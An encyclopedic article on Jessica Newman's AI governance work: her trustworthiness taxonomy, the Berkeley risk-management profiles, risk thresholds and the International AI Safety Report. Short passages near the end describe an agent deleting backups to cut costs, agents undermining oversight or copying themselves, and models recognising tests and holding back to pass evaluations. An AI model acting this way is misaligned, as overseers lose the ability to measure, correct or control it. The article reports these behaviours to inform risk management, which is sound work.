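# Jessica Newman on AI security, trustworthy AI and California AI policy

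## Newman's career and the 2019 report "Toward AI Security"

Jessica Newman is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. She published her earlier work as Jessica Cussins and Jessica Cussins Newman. She has directed the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. During the same period, she wrote on AI security, created a taxonomy of what makes AI trustworthy, worked with others on risk management for general-purpose models, and advised policymakers in California. Much of this work was joint or advisory, and her role ranged from sole author to committee member.

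Newman has a bachelor's degree from Berkeley and a master's from Harvard, with a thesis on big data and predictive health, according to *Jessica Newman*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where she belongs to an AI governance forum. Her degrees are in anthropology and public policy. She also held research positions at the Center for Genetics and Society and at a Harvard programme on science, technology and society. This background probably helps explain why her later work is mostly about who should answer for an AI system and by what procedure. CNAS lists her main interests as comparing national AI strategies and finding ways to hold organisations to account for the AI they build or use.

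Early in her AI career, Newman held several positions at once. An older profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Jessica Cussins Newman*, lists her as AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, research fellow at the Berkeley centre and adviser to The Future Society. By then she had published 18 articles and more than 130 blog posts on emerging technologies. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Her Berkeley fellowship dealt with digital governance and the security implications of AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *AI: Global Governance, National Policy, and Public Trust*, she and Allan Dafoe, who studies the international politics of AI, discussed national strategies, public trust and the dangers of an AI race.

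At Berkeley she went from research fellow to director of the AI Security Initiative, which researches how AI affects global security. She also co-directed the university's AI Policy Hub, which supports research meant to anticipate policy questions. OECD's *Jessica Cussins* lists her in two expert groups of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, one on AI incidents and the other on AI risk and accountability. CNAS also lists her in a working group at IEEE, the engineers' association, on a recommended practice for how organisations govern AI. Her membership shows that she could contribute her views to these groups, but not which parts of their documents she wrote.

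It is unclear whether Newman still runs the initiative. As of August 2026, CNAS called her the initiative's director, as did Tech Policy Press' *Jessica Newman*, an undated contributor's profile. But Madkour uses the same title in *Nada Madkour*, a Substack profile online that month. Tech Policy Press' *Nada Madkour* lists what looks like an earlier post, as a research fellow at the initiative. Berkeley had also advertised the director's job. Mediabistro's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, online by April 2026, describes a director who would run the programme and do their own research on AI security and risk management. Most likely, Madkour has succeeded Newman and the profiles calling Newman director are out of date, but none of these sources dates the change or gives Newman a new post.

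### General-purpose AI and the NIST framework

The advertisement describes the initiative's focus as AI risk management in the public interest. Much of Newman's later work in this area concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A bank can test a fraud detector on the one job it does, but the developer of a general-purpose model may supply the same model to a hospital and to a teenager doing homework, and can't list in advance everything that either will do with it. This makes general procedures for finding and handling risk appealing.

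In the United States a common starting point for such procedures is a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* appeared on 26 January 2023 and is voluntary. NIST spent 18 months on it and drew on more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. The framework sorts the work into four functions:

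- Govern concerns the organisation itself: its rules, its culture, and who is responsible for what.
- Map means working out where a system will operate, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure means testing for those risks and tracking them.
- Manage means deciding which risks to treat first, and treating them.

A hospital that wants a model to sort emergency patients would map the ways in which the model could send a sick person home, measure how often that happens and to which patients, and manage the risk by, say, having a nurse confirm each decision. Governing would include naming the person with authority to switch the model off. NIST says that governing applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of the AI lifecycle, which runs from planning and data collection to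 use and monitoring. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions listed under these functions are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence. This makes the framework easy to adapt, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to say that a company has failed to follow it.

The 2023 text is still current. In August 2026 NIST said that a revised version was in progress, but none seems to have come out by early December. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework. The page's title is the term that NIST now uses for AI in general. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an unsigned guide for company risk staff, attributes the revision to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The guide's forecast that the four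 functions will survive largely intact is plausible.

### From malicious use to resilience

Newman's *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), an early piece on AI and security from February 2018, summarizes a 100-page report by 26 authors from 14 institutions, including OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report covers only deliberate harm done with AI, and only technology that already existed or was likely within five years.

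Their argument, as she relayed it, is that AI makes an attack easier to repeat at scale and puts distance between attacker and victim, which may lower the barrier to violence. AI systems also have their own weak points. An attacker can poison the data from which a model learns, or craft an input that fools it (an "adversarial example"). The 26 authors divided the resulting threats into three overlapping domains, each of which suggests its own defences.

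| Domain | Threats | Possible defences |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyberattacks | Hiring friendly hackers to find flaws; responsible disclosure of weaknesses |
| Physical | Attacks with drones and other machines | Regulating hardware; banning sales of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Political | Surveillance, targeted propaganda, manipulated video | Certifying that images and video are authentic |

In one scenario, someone turns a commercial cleaning robot into an untraceable bomb. Cussins used it to show why a dull measure such as registering robots might be worthwhile.

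The 26 authors also made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that others can misuse their work, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow good practices from fields with more experience of the problem, especially computer security. Finally, a wider range of people should join the discussion. Cussins noted that these were areas for further investigation, not specific policy proposals. Her role was to explain and endorse the report.

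This approach is limited because it covers only harm that someone intends. It applies when a self-driving car misreads a road sign that somebody has tampered with, but not when the car misreads the sign because of snow, although the crash may be just as bad. It also leaves out two governments that rush unreliable systems into service because each fears the other, since neither intends harm.

Newman's 2019 report was titled "Toward AI Security: Global Aspirations for a More Resilient Future". CNAS lists the title without describing the contents, so a comparison with the 2018 article has to rely on the title and her other work of the time. The title suggests that she broadened her approach to include unintended harm and comparisons between states. Resilience is the capacity to withstand trouble from any source, not only attacks, and "Global Aspirations" fits her interest in what different governments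 want from AI, a subject largely absent from her account of the malicious-use report. This is an inference, and the title can't show how well she argued either point.

### Broad and narrow AI security

Newman uses "AI security" broadly to mean the resilience of AI systems and of the societies that depend on them. The Berkeley initiative's programme is equally broad. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes research on how weaknesses in AI systems can affect global security, with examples ranging from automated cyberattacks to disinformation campaigns.

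Most technical writers use "AI security" more narrowly, to mean the protection of AI systems from attack. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center opens with an example in which a few pieces of tape, worth about $1.50, make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. Official documents also use the narrow sense. NIST's *AI Research* treats "secure and resilient" as one of several characteristics of trustworthy AI. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks and defences, with a focus on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

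Under the narrow definition, a faked video of a candidate released two days before an election is not an AI security problem, because nobody has broken into an AI system and the video generator worked as designed. Under the broad definition it is one, because voters depend on being able to tell real footage from false. The 2018 article falls between the two. It covers the video, because somebody meant to deceive, but leaves out the car in the snow.

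But the broad definition of AI security is hard to limit. If a welfare agency's model wrongly cuts off thousands of families, or automation eliminates a town's office jobs, the harm weakens a society that depends on AI and so would seem to count as a security matter. It becomes hard to name an AI policy question that doesn't count, so the definition doesn't help an official with a fixed budget decide what to do first.

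Existing institutions also divide the work more finely. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) cites two American research programmes. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excludes research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds defences against adversarial attack. Calling both subjects "AI security" would not by itself shift funding between them.

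The LessWrong forum post *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* shows that the choice of definition has practical effects. Its author came to the subject through the insecurity of AI systems themselves, and worries that a national-security view is now narrowing "AI security" to the protection of leading AI companies from hostile states. On this account, the two definitions call for completely different expertise and remedies. Guarding a company's servers against spies does not protect a model that a strip of tape can fool. This is a reason to reject the broad definition, which can hide several unrelated jobs under one label, but also a reason to keep it, because a narrow definition can lead people to overlook a real weakness.

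Newman's reasons for accepting the drawbacks of a broad definition of security do not appear in her biographies or in the 2018 article. The best argument for the broad definition is probably that harms nobody is responsible for addressing get overlooked. Misinformation, for example, falls within the Berkeley initiative's idea of security and is among the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove from its framework. The definition is useful for deciding what to study, but it is too loose to be the basis for a rule or a test unless somebody breaks it into parts that an organisation can check one at a time. NIST's framework breaks down trustworthiness in this way, with security as only one part, and Newman adopted that term in her 2023 taxonomy.

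## The 2023 taxonomy of trustworthiness

An AI system is trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that improve themselves, adds that the reliance has to be justified for the system's intended use. Trustworthiness is different from whether people actually trust the system. People can trust a chatbot more than they should because it sounds confident, and doctors can be too wary of a sound medical model to use it.

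By the early 2020s there were many lists of the qualities that would justify relying on an AI system, but they were hard to apply. A bank that tells its engineers to make a loan model "fair" hasn't told them what to measure, or whether to measure it before they collect the data or after the launch. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) reported that practitioners often find such frameworks too general and abstract to be useful, and proposed going through an AI system's life step by step to see where each concern arises.

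NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which organisations are meant to write into their policies and evaluate. On the day the framework appeared, Newman (2023) pointed out in *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* that it doesn't spell out how these characteristics relate to the rest of the risk-management process. The Berkeley centre published her white paper on the problem, "A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence", the same day.

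Newman wrote the paper. It came out of a year's collaboration with AI researchers and other experts, according to Knowledgespeak's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*. She drew on papers, policy documents and extensive interviews, and the centre held an expert workshop in July 2022. NIST had not finished its framework by then, so she must have based much of the taxonomy on drafts.

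### How the taxonomy works

This description draws on Newman's article and outside summaries of the 78-page paper. Claude Baudoin, a consultant who co-chaired an AI task force at the standards body OMG, posted the most detailed summary in an online forum thread, Roza's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness* (2023). He suggested picturing a grid with the stages of the AI lifecycle along one side and the characteristics of trustworthiness along the other.

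The taxonomy divides the AI lifecycle into seven stages. They follow NIST's version of the lifecycle, which, as NIST's *Audience* (2023) explains, adapts an earlier one from the OECD. In the first six stages, a team plans the system, gathers and prepares the data, builds the model, tests it, deploys it, and then runs and monitors it. The seventh, "use or impacted by", refers more to a group of people than to a period of time, namely those who use the system or are affected by it. NIST wants these people to help developers understand what the system could do to them and where its limits should lie.

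Seven of the eight characteristics are NIST's. The meanings in the table condense the definitions in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack, copes with unexpected events, and fails gracefully if it has to fail |
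| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached a decision and what the decision means |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about them |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers deal with discrimination and unequal access |
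| Responsible practice and use | Newman's addition |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that doesn't work can't be trustworthy however private or secure it is. It treats accountability and transparency as relevant to all the others. NIST also warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time won't make a system trustworthy.

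NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also discusses responsible practice at the start, in terms of human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability, but does not count it as a characteristic of trustworthiness. Newman's taxonomy does, which gives the conduct of the people who build and run a system the same standing as the qualities of the system. This seems right, because a company can sell an accurate, secure and well-documented model for a purpose nobody has tested.

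The taxonomy's seven stages and eight characteristics form a grid of 56 cells, among which Newman distributed 150 properties. The average is fewer than three per cell, but Baudoin found that some cells hold one property and many hold two to four, while one holds 26. A team that addressed only that cell would cover more than a sixth of the properties but only one of the 56 cells. This unevenness isn't necessarily a flaw, since some concerns may cluster at one stage, but it makes "percentage complete" a useless score.

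The paper also links each property to the relevant subcategories of NIST's framework, where readers can look for tools and guidance. Newman gives the example of an accessibility researcher, who can go straight to the subcategories that matter most for that subject. The paper also links properties to documents from the OECD, the European Commission and the European telecoms standards body ETSI. Some properties go further than NIST's framework. One is the ability to opt out of an AI system, which is a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights but is less explicit in NIST's framework.

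### An illustration: a model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company wants a model to rank job applications. The following questions, which are not from the taxonomy, illustrate how a grid of this kind can guide a team.

At the planning stage, validity depends on what the company chooses to have the model predict. A model that learns from past hiring decisions will predict whom managers would choose, rather than who would do the job well. The company can correct this cheaply now, but correcting it later would be very expensive. Responsible practice at this stage includes deciding whether applicants can ask for a person to read their applications instead.

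Fairness and privacy conflict when the team collects data. To find out whether the old applications carry a bias against disabled people, for example, the company has to know which applicants were disabled, but privacy is a reason not to hold that information at all. Somebody has to decide whether to keep it, perhaps in a separate file that only the testers can open.

In its first month of use, the model shortlists 60 of 600 men and 40 of 400 women, which is 10% of each. A year later it shortlists 60 of 600 men and 20 of 400 women, so a woman is now half as likely as a man to be shortlisted. Nobody has changed the model, but perhaps the company has begun to advertise different jobs, or applicants have begun to write their letters with chatbots. A fairness test at launch would have found nothing wrong. Even equal rates wouldn't prove the system fair, because, as NIST notes, a system with balanced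 predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. This could happen if a blind applicant's screen reader couldn't handle the application form.

Making an AI system fair requires different work when a team is gathering data than it does a year after launch. A list of principles doesn't show this difference, which is the best reason to organize the taxonomy by both characteristic and lifecycle stage.

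### Filling in the list without improving the system

A team could work through Newman's list of 150 properties and change nothing, and there is good evidence that people treat checklists this way. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analysed 73,922 answers that researchers gave on the checklists for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a follow-up question contradicted the answer to the main one, and 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. Companies, unlike researchers, have customers to lose, but they also have deadlines and may rush through a list as long as Newman's.

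Defenders of checklists can answer that a list is meant to get people started. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a training course that uses a checklist to solve the problem of "where to begin". Users are supposed to adapt the questions and add their own, and the course material includes a warning that completing the list does not guarantee compliance. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) passes on similar advice from earlier research that toolkits should reject box-ticking and make ethics a collective job covering business decisions as well as design. Newman similarly offered her paper as something that may help teams assess their own process.

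This is a fair defence of the taxonomy as an aid to thinking, but it gives up any claim that a completed taxonomy would prove something to an outsider. A hospital buying a model should still ask for the test results. Those may be hard to get, since even specialists have been better at naming the qualities of trustworthy AI than at checking for them. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found that 34 did not explicitly use any verification or validation method.

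### Properties that conflict

Other properties can clash as fairness and privacy do in the hiring example. NIST notes that a system may have to become less accurate to be easier to interpret, and that techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Yet the literature tends to present a trustworthy system as having all the properties at once. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) criticises the literature for offering no structured way to describe how organisations handle the trade-offs when they achieve each property only in part. A longer list makes this problem worse, because 150 properties form 11,175 possible pairs. Most of these will never clash, but no author could write instructions for all those that might.

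A list can reveal a conflict while there is still time to decide how to resolve it. NIST says the decision depends on the values at stake in each case, and that organisations should make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST's *Manage* describes the formal step of weighing a system's risks against its benefits and deciding whether to proceed. In the hiring case, a named manager would write down why the company holds data on disability and who may see it. The record is worth having, even though two companies could record opposite decisions and both be following the guidance.

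### Words with more than one meaning

A shared vocabulary helps only if people mean the same things by it. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI researchers use the language of trustworthy AI. It searched 2.3 million AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 and found that about 14% contained at least one of 13 keywords connected with the subject. It then read the titles and abstracts of the most cited 2021 papers that used the keywords, and found that researchers mostly used them as NIST does. The exception was "bias", which half the time meant unfair discrimination, as it usually does in policy, and half the time meant a useful technical component of an algorithm. Some papers on "safety" or "reliability" were about using AI to make something else safer or more reliable.

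Governments also differ with one another. CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* compares the United States with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. All five want a human to be responsible when an AI system does harm, but none has defined how to identify that person. They disagree about who an explanation is for.

Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues compiled a dictionary for NIST, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, which is one remedy for ambiguous terms. Newman's approach of breaking each characteristic into properties should also remove some of the ambiguity. The question "can an applicant opt out?" is much harder to misread than the word "fair", which can mean many things. But this approach can't remove the disagreement over who is accountable, because that disagreement is political.

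A more basic dispute is over what "trustworthy" means. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, argue that trustworthiness depends partly on the user's perception and varies with the situation, for example with how little time the user has to decide. If so, developers cannot build it entirely into a system, whatever standards they meet. They are right that the situation matters, and NIST agrees. But if trustworthiness is a perception, a persuasive but unreliable system could count as trustworthy. Mehrotra and colleagues criticize the research they reviewed for conflating trust with trustworthiness, and Newman's list makes more sense if the two are kept separate.

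### Assessments that go out of date

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that assessing a system at a single point in time no longer works for AI agents, which may exist for only seconds and don't behave the same way twice. They scored thirteen frameworks from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit, giving credit only for what a framework specified and none for general advice. NIST's framework did fairly well on governance but got 0 on audit, because it has no defined method for turning measurements into a verdict. None of the thirteen was ready for continuous checking in all three areas.

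Newman's taxonomy was not one of the thirteen, and the only framework to reach level 4 overall was the authors' own, on a scale they had designed. The criticism still applies, because the taxonomy refers readers to NIST's framework for tools. The criticism is also consistent with a mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced in June 2026, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

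The taxonomy does have an "operate and monitor" stage, so a team that used it as intended would not stop at launch. Lupo and colleagues' own design supports a better reply. They separate the list of requirements for a system from the machinery that tests it, so the same machinery can be used with many different lists. Newman's properties could supply such a list if somebody turned each one into a test with a pass mark. That looks easy for some properties, like the ability to opt out, but it probably isn't possible for much of "responsible practice".

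The taxonomy can go out of date too. Its cross-references point to numbered subcategories of a framework that NIST is now revising. One subcategory, Measure 2.12, covers environmental impact, and the White House has told NIST to remove references to climate change. If NIST drops or renumbers subcategories, someone will have to redo the mapping.

### Who has used it

No company or public agency seems to have published an account of using the taxonomy, although some may have used it privately. Baudoin recommended it to fellow practitioners as important work but warned that it was "not for the faint of heart".

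*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) lists the taxonomy in its references as an unpublished work. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Newman to support the point that many frameworks for trustworthy AI come from North American and European institutions and so are unlikely to reflect how other cultures understand trust. Her taxonomy has the same limitation, since the sources Baudoin picks out are all from the United States or the European Union.

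Newman's list has not replaced the ones it drew on. The 2026 survey of self-improving systems has its own eight groups of requirements, based on NIST and EU guidelines. The Berkeley standards profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), organizes part of its guidance under NIST's characteristics.

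## Risk management for general-purpose AI: the Berkeley standards profile and the International AI Safety Report

A standards profile adapts general risk-management guidance to one kind of technology or user. The Berkeley centre's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* does this for general-purpose models. Anthony Barrett is the first of its eight authors and Newman the second. The profile doesn't identify who wrote each part, but its discussion of how to build trustworthiness into company policy cites Newman's taxonomy and, drawing on it, adds a heading for responsible practice to NIST's seven characteristics. The first version came out in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025.

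### Why general-purpose models need their own guidance

Barrett, Newman and their co-authors give two reasons for separate guidance besides the lack of a single intended use. Many products rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can cause problems in every product built on it. If a thousand employers screen applicants with one model, an applicant it underrates may get no interviews from any of them. These models also have "emergent" properties, which are abilities or weaknesses that their developers did not plan and may discover late. The authors therefore recommend deeper assessments than a simple system needs, with a longer time horizon and at more points in the AI lifecycle.

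The guidance is mainly for the small number of organisations that develop the largest models. It also covers research models that are only used internally, since anyone with access could misuse them. Only some of it applies to firms that build products on somebody else's model. Each task falls to whoever has the information or ability to do it. For example, only the developer can examine the training data, while a hospital knows better how its nurses will use the model's answers.

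The guidance follows the NIST framework subcategory by subcategory. For most subcategories, the authors pick out the most useful parts of NIST's companion playbook and add their own advice. They also designed the profile to fit ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for managing AI risk, and published a separate document that matches their guidance to clauses of that standard and of the EU AI Act. A company that already uses NIST's framework or the ISO standard can add to its existing procedures. It still needs other guidance for ordinary computer security and industry-specific rules.

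### The nine priority steps

NIST's framework is not a checklist, but in the profile the authors pick out nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it:

1. Review the other steps before each major decision on whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model.
2. Take responsibility for the risks that the organisation is best placed to assess or control.
3. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk.
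4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of the model, and their likely effects, for example on people's rights.
5. Work out whether the model could cause significant, severe or catastrophic harm.
6. Have red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses.
7. Keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.
8. Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and gradual release.
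9. Tell regulators, customers, affected communities and others about the risks that remain.

The decision on whether to proceed comes first on the list because it depends on all the other steps. Some steps include fairly specific advice. Under the eighth step, a developer should increase the computing power used for training by no more than about three times at once, and test the model after each increase, so that a dangerous ability may show up while it is still weak. Under the ninth, a developer may leave details of a security flaw out of its public documents, especially if auditors can see those details.

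The third step, setting thresholds, matters most because without them a company can finish its tests and still have no reason to stop. A developer can express its thresholds in numbers, words or both. It should consider what users and the wider public would find unacceptable, as well as how much risk it is willing to accept itself. The profile relies here on NIST's framework, which says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage those risks. For models with unknown abilities, the profile also suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold.

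### From identifying a risk to making a decision

For example, a model might help criminals break into computer networks. The developer lists this as a foreseeable misuse even if it intended the model only for honest programmers, because a model that can write good software can also write parts of an attack. The developer then rates the possible harm, and the profile includes cyberweapons among the misuses that could be catastrophic. Red teams test the model before and after its final round of training, since that training can introduce new abilities or weaknesses.

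Suppose 4 of 100 amateurs can break into a replica of a hospital's network with the tools they already have. The developer has decided never to release a model that raises this number to 12. Because tests can miss things, it sets its working limit at 8. With the new model, 9 amateurs succeed, which is over the working limit, so the developer does not release it. It adds safeguards, and in a second test only 5 succeed. It can now begin a gradual release from its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a user.

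The answer may be different if the developer wants to let people download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model and may be able to remove its safeguards, so the authors want red teams to check whether the safeguards survive retraining. If retraining brings the number of successful amateurs back up to 9, the developer should not release the weights, because it can't recall them later. The authors accept that openness has real benefits, including review by more people, but argue that developers can provide many of these benefits in other ways, such as by publishing the weights of smaller models.

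The outcome of this example depends largely on the limits of 8 and 12, and the profile does not provide such numbers. Two developers who set different limits could follow all nine steps, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

Newman's team tested the 2023 version on four released models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how fully each developer had carried out each step, as they explained in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press. They later tested the guidance for version 1.1 on newer models. Such a trial can show whether outsiders can apply the guidance, but not whether it would have changed a developer's decision. A low rating may also mean only that a company kept its work private.

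### Intolerable risks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer adequately reduced them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) offered advice on how to do this in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Newman is the last of the five authors.

A threshold can refer to the computing power behind a model, to what the model can do, or to risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk is what people ultimately care about, and some researchers want to define thresholds mainly by it. But Raman and colleagues point out that risk estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may span too wide a range to set a threshold. Capability is often easier to test, but it is an imperfect proxy for risk, since a model that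 can write attack code is less dangerous if only twenty vetted researchers can use it.

The authors advise developers to compare a model with a suitable base case, such as the amateurs' existing tools in the hospital example, so that they can tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. They also advise developers to leave room for error and settle thresholds with outsiders. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. This seems right, because a company without a threshold will have to choose one when it has a finished model and a launch date. However, a rough threshold is easier to dispute once following it becomes expensive. The authors recommend thresholds for some outcomes but say they do not explicitly draw red lines, so developers and governments still have to make much of the hard choice.

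The paper is also unusually broad. Its eight categories are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- models that escape human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic content, including images of child sexual abuse
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

A November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After workshops and written feedback, the authors added harms that build up as organisations adopt AI in important areas of life. This wider scope resembles Newman's broad definition of AI security and has the same weakness. A developer can decide not to release a model that helps people attack hospitals, but when discrimination comes from thousands of separate decisions by banks and employers, it is much harder to identify which release makes it intolerable.

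In June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that new models had begun to approach established risk thresholds, most of which leading companies had set for themselves. They concluded that "we must learn how to say no" to some releases.

### A separate profile for agents

Version 1.1 of the profile listed agentic AI as a subject for later work, and the Berkeley group published a separate profile for it in February 2026. Newman is the second of its six authors, after Madkour, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Agents need separate guidance because they make decisions on their own and can set themselves smaller goals. For example, if a company tells an agent to cut its computing bill, the agent may decide to delete the backups, and a test of the underlying model's answers could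 easily miss this.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) credits the group with identifying real risks, such as agents that undermine oversight or copy themselves, but objects that the proposed controls would work only if those risks were absent. The objection is fair for any control that the agent can reach. The 2025 profile includes a more robust option, which is to arrange for a data centre's operator to physically shut down the hardware. But the profile proposes this for large training runs, and it would be much harder to do with an agent running on thousands of customers' machines.

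### The International AI Safety Report

Unlike the Berkeley documents, the *International AI Safety Report* is meant to give governments a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including a panel that gives technical feedback and has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

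Newman was one of the 24 members of the writing group for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The group worked under the chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. The list of contributors does not link group members to particular passages, so the size of her contribution is unclear.

The writers have full discretion over the content but make no specific policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same account of the evidence. The report is still not neutral in every respect, because somebody has to choose its subjects. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. Bengio explains that uncertainty is especially high at the frontier and that a United Nations panel can deal with the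 wider concerns. By contrast, Newman's Berkeley colleagues had widened their list of intolerable risks to include discrimination and economic disruption.

The most concrete finding on risk management is that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Many include "if-then" commitments, which require the company to add a specific protection if a model can do a specific dangerous thing. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls such commitments practical but says that risk-management frameworks are still immature worldwide, with few quantitative benchmarks.

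Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become less reliable. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. In the hospital example, a margin of safety helps if the test is slightly inaccurate, but a model that recognises the test and holds back could bring the count down from 9 to 4. The developer would then see no problem, and the condition that triggers an if-then commitment would never be met. Raman and colleagues made deception during evaluations one of their three case studies.

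Security analyses by AI companies also indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI to help with cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. This may have been reasonable if the safeguards worked well, but Newman and her co-authors had urged companies to respond to such serious doubt by withholding some models.

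Bengio's team describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The international report can only describe this problem, but Newman and her colleagues had already argued in the Berkeley paper on thresholds for acting early with imperfect rules.

### Open problems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), published in the same month as the second edition, surveys problems the field has not solved. Newman is one of its 29 authors, but according to a note, authorship doesn't necessarily mean endorsement of everything in the paper. The paper covers five stages of risk management: planning, identifying risks, analysing how likely and severe they are, evaluating whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. For each stage,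 it reviews the literature and names the people best placed to deal with each problem, but it does not propose solutions.

The paper sorts the problems into three kinds because each needs a different response. The examples and responses in this table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Kind of problem | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus | How to test a model that can recognise a test | More research |
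| Frontier AI does not fit established risk management | Standards begin with a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has countless uses | Change the standards or the companies' practices |
| Organisations do not carry out what experts agree on | Red teams get too little time before a launch | Money, deadlines or enforcement |

The distinction is useful because people often apply the remedy for one kind of problem to another. More research won't help a red team that has three days to test a model, and a law requiring reliable tests won't help if nobody knows how to design them.

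Some of this criticism applies to Newman's own work. Ziosi and colleagues say that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow systems, and that companies' new safety practices may even undermine established methods. The Berkeley profile is meant to bridge this gap, but it inherits much of its structure from the older guidance. Ziosi and colleagues also cite the profile among several independent proposals, and warn that without a joint effort to identify the open problems, such initiatives may rest on flawed assumptions or duplicate one another. Barrett, Newman and their co-authors had already acknowledged that best practices were at an early stage and that their guidance rested partly on their own judgment.

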